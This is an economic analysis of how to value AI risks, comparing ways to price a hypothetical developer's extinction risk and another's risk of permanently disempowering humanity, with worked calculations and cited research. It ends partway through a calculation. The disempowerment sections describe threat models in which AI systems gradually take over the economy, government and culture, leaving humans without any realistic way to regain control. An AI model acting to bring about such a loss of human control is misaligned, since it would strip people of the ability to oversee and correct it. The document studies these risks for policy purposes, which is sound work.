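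Analysts can keep the weights and avoid the discount. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American group that assesses the value of medicines, publishes a measure that counts each added year of life equally, whatever the patient's age, illness or disability. Under WHO's standard life table, a blind person and a sighted person who die at the same age likewise lose the same number of years. For B, that means counting 50 years for each person killed, blind or sighted, and using disability weights only for survivors whom the pandemic made ill.

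## Valuing human extinction

Developer C's models carry a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of killing everyone alive. If an analyst treats those deaths like any others, the arithmetic is short:

8 billion / 10 million = 800 expected deaths a year

800 × $14.2 million = $11.4 billion a year

At the same rate of $14.2 million per death, the extinction of eight billion people comes to about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand years of world output. At the world-average value of $2.4 million per death, it comes to $19 quadrillion, and C's yearly figure drops to $1.9 billion.

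No one could ever pay or receive $114 quadrillion. Economists and philosophers have criticized several parts of this kind of calculation, and some of their objections apply to the $114 quadrillion figure but not to the $11.4 billion figure.

### Small risks and certain death

Multiplying $14.2 million by 8 billion assumes that the amount people would pay to avoid a risk of death rises in proportion to the risk, up to certain death. The amount can't keep rising that way because people can't pay more than they have.

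In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that at $10 million per death, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than the average yearly US income of about $85,000, but Jones points out that income arrives every year and the payment protects 40 or more years of remaining life. If the danger is a one-time risk in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment out at 5% to 10% of their income a year.

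An American who earns $85,000 a year for 40 years could not pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death, even if the payment were spread over those years. The earnings total $3.4 million, less than a quarter of that amount.

Jones's model also gives a way to see where proportionality breaks down. He measures the satisfaction people get from consumption c as a constant minus 1/c, so each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. If someone has to pay out of a single year's consumption, the most they would give up to remove a risk is then

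payment = c × r / (1 + r), where r = VSL × risk / c

The table uses Jones's figures of $10 million for the value of a statistical life (VSL) and $56,000 for yearly consumption.

| Risk of death removed | VSL × risk | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1 | $1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $8,500 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $36,000 |
| Certain death | $10 million | $55,700 |

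The two columns agree for small risks, begin to separate at about 1 in 1,000, and differ widely above that. In *The Big One*, a review of Richard Posner's book on catastrophes, Parson (2007) also puts the limit at roughly 1 in 1,000, and writes that consistent models of choice give a constant value per death for risks below it.

This is the best defence of the $11.4 billion. C's risk to each person is 1 in 10 million a year, which is far below the limit. Removing it is worth $1.42 a year to someone with a VSL of $14.2 million, and 8 billion such people would together pay $11.4 billion. The calculation does not require a price for extinction. The $114 quadrillion appears only when the analyst multiplies the VSL by the population first, and it is wrong as an estimate of what people would pay to avoid certain extinction.

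This part of the harm is also the same whether people die separately or all at once. A person who cares only about their own survival loses as much by dying in a car crash as by dying in an extinction. So $11.4 billion is a reasonable estimate of what living people would pay to protect their own lives, if the analyst accepts the American rate for everyone. The harder objections concern what that estimate leaves out.

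### Several dangers at once

Analysts usually value each risk separately and add the results. In 2015 the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that this method fails for dangers so large that avoiding them would change how rich a society is.

The payment formula shows why. Suppose a society faces two dangers, a pandemic and a war, and r is 1.5 for each. It would pay 1.5/2.5, or 60% of its consumption, to avoid either one alone. For both together r is 3, so it would pay 3/4, or 75%. Adding the separate amounts gives an impossible 120%.

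The order of spending matters too. Suppose that protection against either danger costs half of whatever consumption the society has left. Each project passes its own test, since 60% is more than 50%. Now compare the total harm from each choice, counting 1 divided by the remaining share of consumption, plus 1.5 for each danger that remains:

Neither project: 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4

One project: 1/0.5 + 1.5 = 3.5

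Both projects: 1/0.25 + 0 = 4

The society should pay for one project and accept the other danger, even though each project looked worthwhile alone. In 2021 Martin and Pindyck extended their method to deaths by converting them into an equivalent drop in consumption. They found that avoiding major pandemics was worth 10% or more of yearly consumption. When the sums are that large, a society can't simply add the cost of averting a second or third danger of the same kind to its spending.

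C's r is about 0.000025, so adding its risk to those of the other three hypothetical developers produces an error too small to show up in any rounded figure. The objection applies to governments that add up the risks from everything that might destroy them.

### How much prevention is worth

Jones wanted to know how much of its income a society should spend each year to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In his model, one person represents the whole society and divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which extinction either happens or is permanently avoided. The baseline risk is 1%. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of it. He values an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption and gives no weight to future generations.

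The best choice in this baseline is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

His inputs are guesses, so he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP. About 65% of the runs recommended spending at least 1%, but 33% recommended nothing at all, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. According to Jones, spending is worthwhile only if

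ξ × T × W > 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years and W is the value of removing that risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3.

Over ten years C's risk is 1 in a million, ten thousand times smaller than Jones's baseline. The product falls from 3 to 0.0003, so optimal spending on C under the model would be zero. This is because the model assumes that a given proportional cut in risk costs a large share of GDP however small the risk is. But a safeguard at one company might cost a few million dollars, and halving C's risk is worth $5.7 billion a year at the American rate. For a risk this small, comparing that value with the safeguard's actual price is a better guide than Jones's model.

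Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the method that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in one. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of such an event over a decade therefore lowers each American's risk by at least 0.055 points:

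0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 American lives

At $7 million each, near the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a programme of vaccines, protective equipment, disease monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research could achieve the cut for less than $400 billion. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefit is $8 trillion, about 20 times the cost.

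Shulman and Thornley's use of the VSL is sound, since a cut of 0.055 points over ten years is about 1 in 18,000 a year for each person. The 0.1-point cut is harder to defend. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds resembling ours and judge it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. To argue that the danger is large enough to allow such a cut, they rely on the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over a century. They count all of that 10% as events with at least 5 billion deaths, but an existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and it could leave most people alive.

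The result would be the same if 5 billion people died and the survivors rebuilt everything within a century, so it is also not a valuation of extinction.

### No one left to compensate

Economists often defend cost-benefit analysis on the grounds that the people who gain from a decision could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so a dollar figure has no meaning here if it stands for a sum that would make up for the loss.

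Defenders of the $11.4 billion figure can answer that people killed in car crashes never receive compensation either. People pay beforehand to make crashes less likely, and they can do the same for extinction. I think this answer supports the figure but not every use of it. Making C liable for harm would not deter it from causing extinction, because its owners and everyone who might sue would be dead. Any payment would have to come in advance, and some people would refuse to accept the risk for $1.42 a year or any other sum.

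The empty cell for C's economic loss can hold only losses to people who have not been born. Analysts add to the VSL only losses that fall on people other than the victims, and extinction leaves no survivors. All the lost output of the living is consumption that the victims themselves would have enjoyed, so adding it to the $11.4 billion would count it twice.

### People who would never be born

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because survivors could rebuild and human history might continue for an enormously long time. He expected most people to hold the opposite view.

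Expected deaths and monetized harm both count every death equally, so they imply the answer Parfit rejected, that the first 99% of deaths make a greater difference than the last 1%. With today's population, killing 99% means 7.92 billion deaths, or $112.5 quadrillion at the American value of a statistical life. Killing the last 80 million people adds $1.1 quadrillion, or 1% of the total.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) gives a crude estimate of what this leaves out. He supposes that 10 billion people at a time, each living 100 years, could occupy the Earth for another billion years. That is 100 million new lives a year, or 10^17 in all. Counting these lives, C's risk amounts to 10 billion expected lives lost a year instead of 800.

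Ethicists disagree about whether those lives belong in the total. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, so preventing a good life from starting is a loss. In a 2007 article on human extinction, Matheny argued that preventing even very improbable extinction events could be cost-effective because the consequences are so grave. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), he estimated that halving the risk of an extinction-level asteroid strike this century would be worth far more than it cost.

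On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is then terrible for the 8 billion people who die, but people who never exist lose nothing. If that is right, we should count 800 expected deaths for C.

Kent asks for whom the missing generations are a loss. He answers that they are a loss both for the people who never get to exist and for us, deprived of successors, but he concedes that both answers raise problems. He also points to British radiation rules, which give people in the future at least as much protection as people today. This supports counting the missing generations less than it seems to, because the rules protect people who will be alive when stored waste might leak. Someone with a person-affecting view can accept them while denying that it would be bad if nobody were born.

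In May 2026 the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh gave a lecture on the economics of extinction, which the Treasury published as *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value, and notes that people talk about being good ancestors and dream about their great-great-grandchildren. He also argues that markets and governments neglect future people because they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue.

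The total view also has awkward consequences. Parfit showed that it implies a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Shulman and Thornley add the practical objection that the argument from future lives "overshoots". If the loss of those lives outweighs everything else, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk. They might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and voters would remove any government that tried.

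Shulman and Thornley would instead count what living people are willing to pay for humanity's future. If Americans would give $5 a year each, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis could justify $1.65 billion a year for refuges and similar projects. Surveys suggest the amount would depend on how much people had thought about the matter. In a 2019 study they cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

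Even modest concern for future people raises these estimates. When Jones added a future population the size of today's, with each life worth twice an average American's remaining life, his recommended spending rose from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The same assumption would triple C's $11.4 billion to $34 billion.

### Discounting the future

Anyone who does count future people has to decide whether a life in 500 years matters as much as a life today. Leigh writes society's welfare as a sum over all future years, multiplying each year's satisfaction by a discount factor and a survival term. The survival term is 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. The discount rate therefore determines how much welfare extinction removes from the sum.

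The next table applies several rates to Kent's 100 million new lives a year.

| Yearly discount rate | Future lives lost, after discounting | C's expected loss a year, living and future people |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, for a billion years | 10^17 | 10 billion lives |
| 1% | 10 billion | 1,800 lives |
| 3% | 3.3 billion | 1,130 lives |
| 7% | 1.4 billion | 940 lives |

The discount rate affects the valuation of C far more than any other choice. At the 3% and 7% rates that American agencies use, the entire future of humanity counts for less than half as much as the people alive now, while at a zero rate it counts for 12.5 million times as much.

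There are strong reasons to discount money, because a dollar invested today grows and richer future generations will gain less from an extra dollar. Neither reason shows that a person born later matters less. Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* therefore uses a rate of zero as its baseline and tests other rates afterwards. Matheny also thought that the study of extinction didn't need discounting.

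A zero rate doesn't by itself justify a figure of 10^17 lives, because humanity might die out from some other cause. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at 1 in 6. If that risk stayed constant, at about 0.18% a year, humanity would last another 550 years on average. That amounts to about 55 billion future lives, which would reduce C's total from 10 billion lives a year to about 6,300. Someone who thinks the risk is high now can expect a billion-year future only if they also believe that this period is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall almost to nothing.

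### Losses without a limit

An expected value exists only if the sum of probabilities times losses is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, a 2009 argument about climate change, describes conditions under which it is not. He assumed that scarce data about extreme outcomes leave a fat tail of very bad possibilities, and that the harm from lost consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

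Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of cutting consumption to a half, a 0.5% chance of cutting it to a quarter, a 0.25% chance of cutting it to an eighth, and so on. Measure the harm as 1/c, as in Jones's model:

0.01 × 2 + 0.005 × 4 + 0.0025 × 8 + ... = 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02 + ...

Every step adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit unless the analyst caps the harm. Capping it where consumption falls to about a thousandth of its normal level gives 0.2, and capping it at a millionth gives 0.4. Weitzman proposed setting the cap with something like the value of a statistical life, which is again a rate derived from small risks.

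William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinite result depends on a special combination of assumptions. If it held in general, people would give up nearly everything they had to avoid the slightest chance of extinction, and nobody behaves that way. Pindyck argued that if there is a limit to how much the last bit of consumption can be worth, a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. These replies are persuasive criticisms of the infinite result, but they don't refute Weitzman's practical point that when the worst cases dominate, the answer depends heavily on the limit.

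For C the cap is less arbitrary than it is for climate damage, because extinction can't kill more than 8 billion people. Leigh notes that Jones's estimates don't rely on the theorem either, and in Jones's model death is a large but finite loss. The cap becomes arbitrary again only if the analyst counts future people, since nobody knows where to stop counting them.

### How physicists and a judge priced the end of the world

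The choice between deaths and dollars for a tiny extinction risk became a serious question around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was preparing to start a new particle collider. Some people worried that collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched into strange matter. In the worst case, this would have reduced the Earth to a ball about 100 metres across. Most physicists thought the theory ruled this out. They also reasoned that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

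A team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used this evidence to calculate that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, a limit it called "safe and stringent." Kent multiplied this limit by the world's population at the time, 6 billion, and got up to 120 expected deaths. A second team's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, corresponds to up to 60,000 expected deaths.

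Kent argued that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill exactly 120 people. If people dislike gambling with lives, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN team, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the global population. Kent's multiplication is ordinary risk analysis, and it made clear a potential loss that is easy to miss in a probability of 2 in 100 million. But the physicists had calculated an upper limit, and the true risk could have been zero, as Kent stresses, so a fair restatement is "up to 120 expected deaths" rather than "120 expected deaths."

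Posner used dollars in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He accepted a value of a few million dollars per life for ordinary risks, but cut it a hundredfold for risks below 1 in a million, on the grounds that people tend to ignore dangers that small. Extinction then came to $600 trillion:

6 billion deaths × 2 × $50,000 = $600 trillion

He doubled the deaths to allow for future lives. For the collider he assumed a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million, the same as C's, which made the expected loss about $500 million over ten years. This turned a net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million. Parson shows that with the CERN team's lower limit, the expected loss is only $10 million and the collider has a net benefit again.

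The hundredfold cut also makes some smaller catastrophes cost more than extinction. Posner valued an asteroid strike that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, five times his price for extinction, because its probability was above 1 in a million and he used $2 million per life for such risks. A regulator who used these prices would prefer extinction to the deaths of a quarter of humanity. According to Reason, Posner also put a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion.

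Parson rejects the cut for good reasons. People ignore some tiny risks but overestimate others that they find unfamiliar or frightening. A fixed value per death already makes the payment for a tiny risk tiny. Posner's method would value C at $80 million a year instead of $11.4 billion, and C's danger would not explain the difference.

### Reporting the probability by itself

An analyst can avoid most of these disputes by reporting only that C has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing extinction. That estimate doesn't depend on a value per death, a discount rate or a view about future generations. People who count extinction as 8 billion deaths and people who count it as the loss of 10^17 lives can both accept it, then disagree openly about how low the probability should be.

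The probability of extinction is also easy to compare with other probabilities. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, which might wipe out humanity, hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. C's risk is ten times as high. Some physicists thought an artificial risk below the natural one was acceptable, but Kent replies that an industry couldn't excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

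His own limit is far stricter. British radiation rules did not accept a yearly risk above 1 in a million of an accident that would typically kill about five people. Keeping expected deaths equally low for an event that kills 6 billion gives

5 × 1/1,000,000 / 6 billion = about 1 in 10^15 a year

Counting future lives would make the limit about 1 in 10^22. C's risk is 100 million times the limit that excludes future lives. Kent got both limits by counting deaths, so setting a limit on probability still requires a judgment about how bad extinction is. Whoever sets the limit makes that judgment instead of the analyst who estimates C's risk, which is probably better in a democracy.

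The drawback is that a bare probability can't be added to A's fraud losses or B's pandemic deaths. A regulator with one budget for all four developers still has to decide how much of it to spend on C. Readers may also dismiss 1 in 10 million as zero, much as the physicists dismissed 2 in 100 million.

The probability of extinction may be the least reliable number in the calculation. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) found that people who study existential risk still often quote estimates from badly applied methods when sounder ones exist. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) point out in *Probing the improbable* that a very low calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is correct, and the chance of a mistake in the argument can be much larger than the probability it yields.

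Suppose C's analysts think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their reasoning is wrong, and that in that case the yearly chance of extinction would be 1 in 1,000. That possibility adds 1 in a million to the estimated yearly chance of extinction, ten times the original figure, and raises C's expected deaths from 800 to 8,800 a year. Replacing the American value per death with the world average changes C's monetized harm by a factor of only six.

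## Valuing permanent disempowerment

Developer D's models have a 1 in a million chance each year of permanently disempowering humanity, ten times C's chance of causing extinction. Yet D's expected deaths and expected economic loss are both zero. An analyst who thinks the zeros are wrong can replace them in several ways, but each depends on a judgement that the method can't provide.

### What counts as permanent disempowerment

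*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts survivors as disempowered if they lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it. They could still be numerous and rich. Elections might continue and ministers might sign laws, but neither would affect the decisions that matter.

Delegating tasks to software does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. People already let software fly aircraft and trade shares, but they can change its instructions or switch it off. Whether people keep that ability also distinguishes permanent disempowerment from other outcomes that resemble it.

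| Outcome | Do people survive? | Does any human hold power? | Is there a realistic way back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No |
| Ordinary political oppression | Yes | Yes, the rulers | Yes, through reform, revolt or outside help |
| Temporary loss of control to AI | Yes | Not over the systems involved | Yes, once people regain control |
| Permanent disempowerment | Yes | No | No |

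A regime in which a few people use AI to rule everyone else forever doesn't fit neatly into any row. Some humans would still control the future, but everyone else would lose as much influence as if an AI had taken control. An analyst has to state whether D's probability includes this case.

The starting point is also unclear, because people don't fully control their future now. In a liberal democracy, a majority that wanted to close a particular data centre might not succeed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests count involves value judgements. Two experts who both write "1 in a million" may therefore mean different events.

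### How people could lose influence while output grows

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work. If AI systems do that work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff lose business to firms that don't, and workers lose their wages and the power to strike. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to listen to them, and AI gives it new ways to influence what they think. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, which could make it harder for people to organise. Losing influence over the economy, government or culture makes it harder for people to keep their influence over the other two.

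Gross domestic product can keep growing while people are permanently disempowered. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, with $60 billion going to workers and $40 billion to owners. If AI doubles output to $200 billion while wages fall to $10 billion, workers' share drops from 60% to 5%. Gross domestic product also doesn't show who decides what to produce, and a data centre built to run more AI systems adds as much to it as a hospital of the same cost.

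People might lose influence well before AI systems replace them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output poorly reflects the users' values, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this could become hard to reverse. Firms would need more AI to keep up with AI-managed competitors, livelihoods would come to depend on automated processes, and people would lose the skills to take over again.

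*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the most detailed case against this argument. It argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and that if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The few people who lead the main states and AI companies would also have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost power, and truthful AI advisers would warn them. The post concludes that the convincing versions of the scenario either need AI systems with the wrong goals or leave a few humans in power. Its author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

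Defenders of the scenario reply that taxing AI income could be as hard as taxing multinational companies, which can relabel profits as business costs. The post's objection is still strong against the claim that every human would lose power, but it gives little reassurance to people who own no capital. If D's figure covers only cases where everyone loses power, adding rule by a few could raise it about tenfold.

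*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points out that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true of the formal powers, but Kulveit and colleagues dispute whether those powers would still work once governments no longer needed their voters. Critics also argue that a gradual process leaves time to respond, which helps only if the warning signs appear while people can still reverse it.

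Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects reversals and possibly major social conflict, because societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. If he is right, a smooth slide into disempowerment is less likely, but the estimate of zero deaths for D is also doubtful, because such conflict could kill people.

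Other versions of the scenario also cast doubt on that zero. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from general-purpose AI replacing human workers to a loss of autonomy in which people can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction. D's row in the table of developers represents the version in which everyone stays fed and safe, which is the hardest to value.

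### Why D scores zero

Expected deaths are zero because they exclude what happens to survivors, and expected economic loss is zero because it doesn't count a change in who controls output if output doesn't fall. Monetized harm is also zero because D's scenario has no deaths or injuries to convert into dollars.

The dollar figure could even fall below zero. If an economy run by AI produced 10% more than today's, the extra output would be about $11 trillion a year. D's scenario would then count as an expected gain of $11 million for every year it lasted. The same problem would affect the procedure that Carpenter and colleagues propose, in which insurance underwriters give each imagined catastrophe a probability and a financial loss.

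### Inventing a disability weight

An analyst could treat disempowerment as a condition that makes each year of life less good, and count the loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). With a weight of 0.1, on a scale where 1 is as bad as death, and a horizon of 50 years:

8 billion × 0.1 × 50 = 40 billion DALYs

40 billion / 1 million = 40,000 expected DALYs a year

40,000 × $355,000 = $14.2 billion a year

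D now has more monetized harm than C, whose extinction risk came to $11.4 billion. A weight of 0.08 would make the two harms equal. The next table varies only the weight and the horizon, using weights from the Global Burden of Disease study where there is a comparison.

| Weight | Condition with that weight | Years | D's expected DALYs a year | Value a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | Mildly impaired distance vision | 50 | 1,200 | $0.4 billion |
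| 0.1 | None (a round number) | 10 | 8,000 | $2.8 billion |
| 0.1 | None (a round number) | 50 | 40,000 | $14.2 billion |
| 0.296 | Treated spinal injury below the neck | 50 | 118,400 | $42 billion |
| 0.1 | None (a round number) | 500 | 400,000 | $142 billion |

The highest value is more than 300 times the lowest, and no evidence about D's models would narrow the gap. The published weights measure only lost health, so they don't help. Fifty years roughly covers the remaining lives of people alive now, but a permanent loss also affects their descendants, so choosing a horizon raises the dispute over future generations again.

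### Existing prices for lost liberty

Governments already put money values on slavery and wrongful imprisonment. These values have the advantage that they were worked out without D in mind.

For the UK Home Office, Reed, Roe and colleagues (2018), in *The economic and social costs of modern slavery*, estimated the cost of each victim exploited in Britain. Household crime surveys miss most of these victims, so the researchers interviewed 17 support workers and four police officers about typical cases. They combined the answers with survey data on the injuries that violent and sexual offences cause, and priced each injury as

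likelihood × loss of quality of life × duration × value of a healthy year

They valued a healthy year at about £70,000. A typical victim of sexual exploitation suffers about 117 minor bruises over 274 days, and each bruise lowers quality of life by 2.6% for 10.5 days. Together the bruises amount to a loss of 8.7% of a healthy year, or about £6,100. After adding depression, anxiety, other injuries, lost work and time, and the cost of services and policing, their average was £328,720 per victim. Of the crimes the Home Office had costed, only homicide was higher, at £3.2 million.

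More than 80% of the £328,720 is for physical and emotional harm, and none of it is for the loss of freedom itself. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't capture freedom, autonomy or relationships. The nearest item is lost time, which they value at £5.54 per hour outside work, a rate transport officials use for travel. That item wouldn't apply to D, whose population would keep its free time. The estimate is also meant to show the benefit of preventing exploitation and finding victims sooner, which requires somebody outside the victim's situation who can help, and in D there would be nobody outside.

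Payments for wrongful imprisonment are set differently. In Britain an independent assessor decides each award, up to a legal maximum. According to Parallel Parliament's *Compensation for Miscarriages of Justice (Alteration of Overall Compensation Limits) Order 2025* (2025), the government raised the 2008 limits by 30%, to £1.3 million for people who spent at least ten years in prison and £650,000 for everyone else. Department of Justice Northern Ireland's *Miscarriage of justice statutory maximum compensation limits* (2026), a consultation on the limits there, describes the aim as a balance between fairness to the victims, care with public money and confidence in the justice system, so a limit chosen that way isn't an estimate of what a lost year is worth.

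The limit also provides less compensation per year for longer losses, which makes it a poor model for a loss that never ends. Peter Sullivan spent 38 years in prison for a murder conviction that a court overturned in 2025. At £1.3 million, he would receive at most about £34,000 for each year, compared with £130,000 for someone who served ten. His lawyer told the BBC, in *Murder miscarriage of justice pay out 'not enough'*, that the increase in the limit was only half the rate of inflation since 2008. The scheme also pays only people whose convictions have been reversed or who have been pardoned, so that they can rebuild their lives. Someone who never gets out receives nothing, and permanent disempowerment would leave no independent court to grant a release.

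British officials also use the wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY), which OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* defines as a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one year. The recommended value is £13,000, and HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The low end comes from the value the Treasury already put on a year of full health, and the high end from research on how much income people would trade for greater life satisfaction.

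Of these three measures, the WELLBY comes closest to capturing a loss of influence. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) lists trust in institutions and the ability to influence decisions among the factors that matter for wellbeing. If disempowerment lowered everyone's life satisfaction by one point for 50 years, the loss would be £650,000 per person.

But the measure captures the loss only if people notice it and mind it. The survey question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and a person whom AI systems kept comfortable and entertained might truthfully give a higher number than before. The analyst would then have to count D's scenario as a benefit. The Treasury guidance also reports that losing a job is among the events that reduce wellbeing most, so satisfaction might fall sharply at first. That drop would reflect unemployment, which can happen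 without any loss of self-government.

D's expected annual loss is always 8,000 times the loss assumed for each person, because a 1 in a million chance multiplied by 8 billion people is 8,000. The table uses an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound.

| Price borrowed for D | Assumed loss per person | D's expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| Modern slavery, average victim | $438,000 | $3.5 billion |
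| One WELLBY a year for 50 years | $867,000 | $6.9 billion |
| Maximum award for wrongful imprisonment | $1.73 million | $13.9 billion |
| DALYs, weight 0.1 for 50 years | $1.78 million | $14.2 billion |

The last two rows agree only by accident. One comes from a legal limit on public spending and the other from a round number.

### Asking people what they would pay

Analysts could ask people in a survey what they would pay to remove D's risk. If the average answer were $1 a year, the total would be $8 billion a year. Respondents could consider whatever they value about self-government, and the analysts wouldn't need a disability weight.

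People's answers depend partly on the institutions that disempowerment would destroy. They learn what self-government is worth by voting, reading a press that can criticise the government, and arguing with people who disagree. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems gradually take over much of that culture. A generation that grew up afterwards, living comfortably and reading news written by AI systems, might offer one cent each, which would lower the total to $80 million even though the loss was the same.

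Cost-benefit analysis usually accepts people's preferences as given, so it has no rule for choosing between the two surveys. The earlier answer deserves more trust because people gave it while they could still check facts and hear objections. But this is a judgement about how people should form opinions, which the analyst cannot settle with a survey.

Even today's answers would be unstable. Jedlička notes that leading AI researchers range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic, and that people respond to their own interpretation of events. A respondent's answer would therefore depend heavily on which experts they had heard. Richer people can also offer more, so willingness to pay is an odd measure of the value of equal votes.

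### The value of being able to change course

Economists have a separate argument for caution about irreversible losses. In a 1974 analysis of wild land development, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that postponing an irreversible choice has a value of its own, called option value, when better information is on the way.

Suppose a government could hand its ministries to AI systems today. There is a 90% chance that the systems would serve people well and bring $10 trillion in benefits, and a 10% chance that people would permanently lose control, which the analyst values as a $50 trillion loss. Waiting five years would cost $0.5 trillion and reveal which outcome would occur.

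Hand over now: 0.9 × $10 trillion − 0.1 × $50 trillion = $4 trillion

Wait, then decide: 0.9 × $10 trillion − $0.5 trillion = $8.5 trillion

Keeping the choice open is worth $4.5 trillion. If the government could reverse a bad handover for $1 trillion, handing over now would be worth $8.9 trillion and there would be no reason to wait.

An option value calculation still needs a dollar value for disempowerment, which here is $50 trillion. If that were replaced with the $0 from D's row, handing over control now would be worth $9 trillion and the government should do it at once. But the analyst only needs to know whether the loss exceeds $5 trillion, or about $625 for each person alive, because waiting is better whenever it does. Someone who has no idea what self-government is worth in dollars may still be confident that it is worth more than that.

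The example assumes a single decision and a delay that reveals the truth. Gradual disempowerment has neither, because firms and governments would hand over control in thousands of small steps, each of which might look reversible. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* uses a similar argument to conclude the opposite, that work can wait because people will understand the problem better once it begins. Waiting makes sense only if people will still be able to act on what they learn.

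### A separate line for the probability

An analyst can report D's 1 in a million on its own line, next to the deaths and the dollars, instead of pricing the loss. There is a similar case for giving extinction its own line, but almost everyone agrees that 8 billion deaths would be terrible, while there is less agreement about handing over control. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that leaving decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good outcome. A reader who believes this and a reader who thinks disempowerment is as bad as extinction can use the same probability.

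The disempowerment line should be labeled as covering only cases with survivors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a permanent loss of human agency can overlap with extinction, so a broader line would count some of the same events as an extinction line. The label should also make clear whether permanent rule by a few people counts.

The main objection is that officials can easily ignore a line with no weight. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would halve the risk of D. Its measured benefit is zero, so it fails every cost-benefit test. Unpriced health benefits tend to be overlooked in a similar way when a rule's costs are given in dollars.

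A regulator can meet part of this objection by working backwards from the cost:

$10 million / 0.0000005 = $20 trillion

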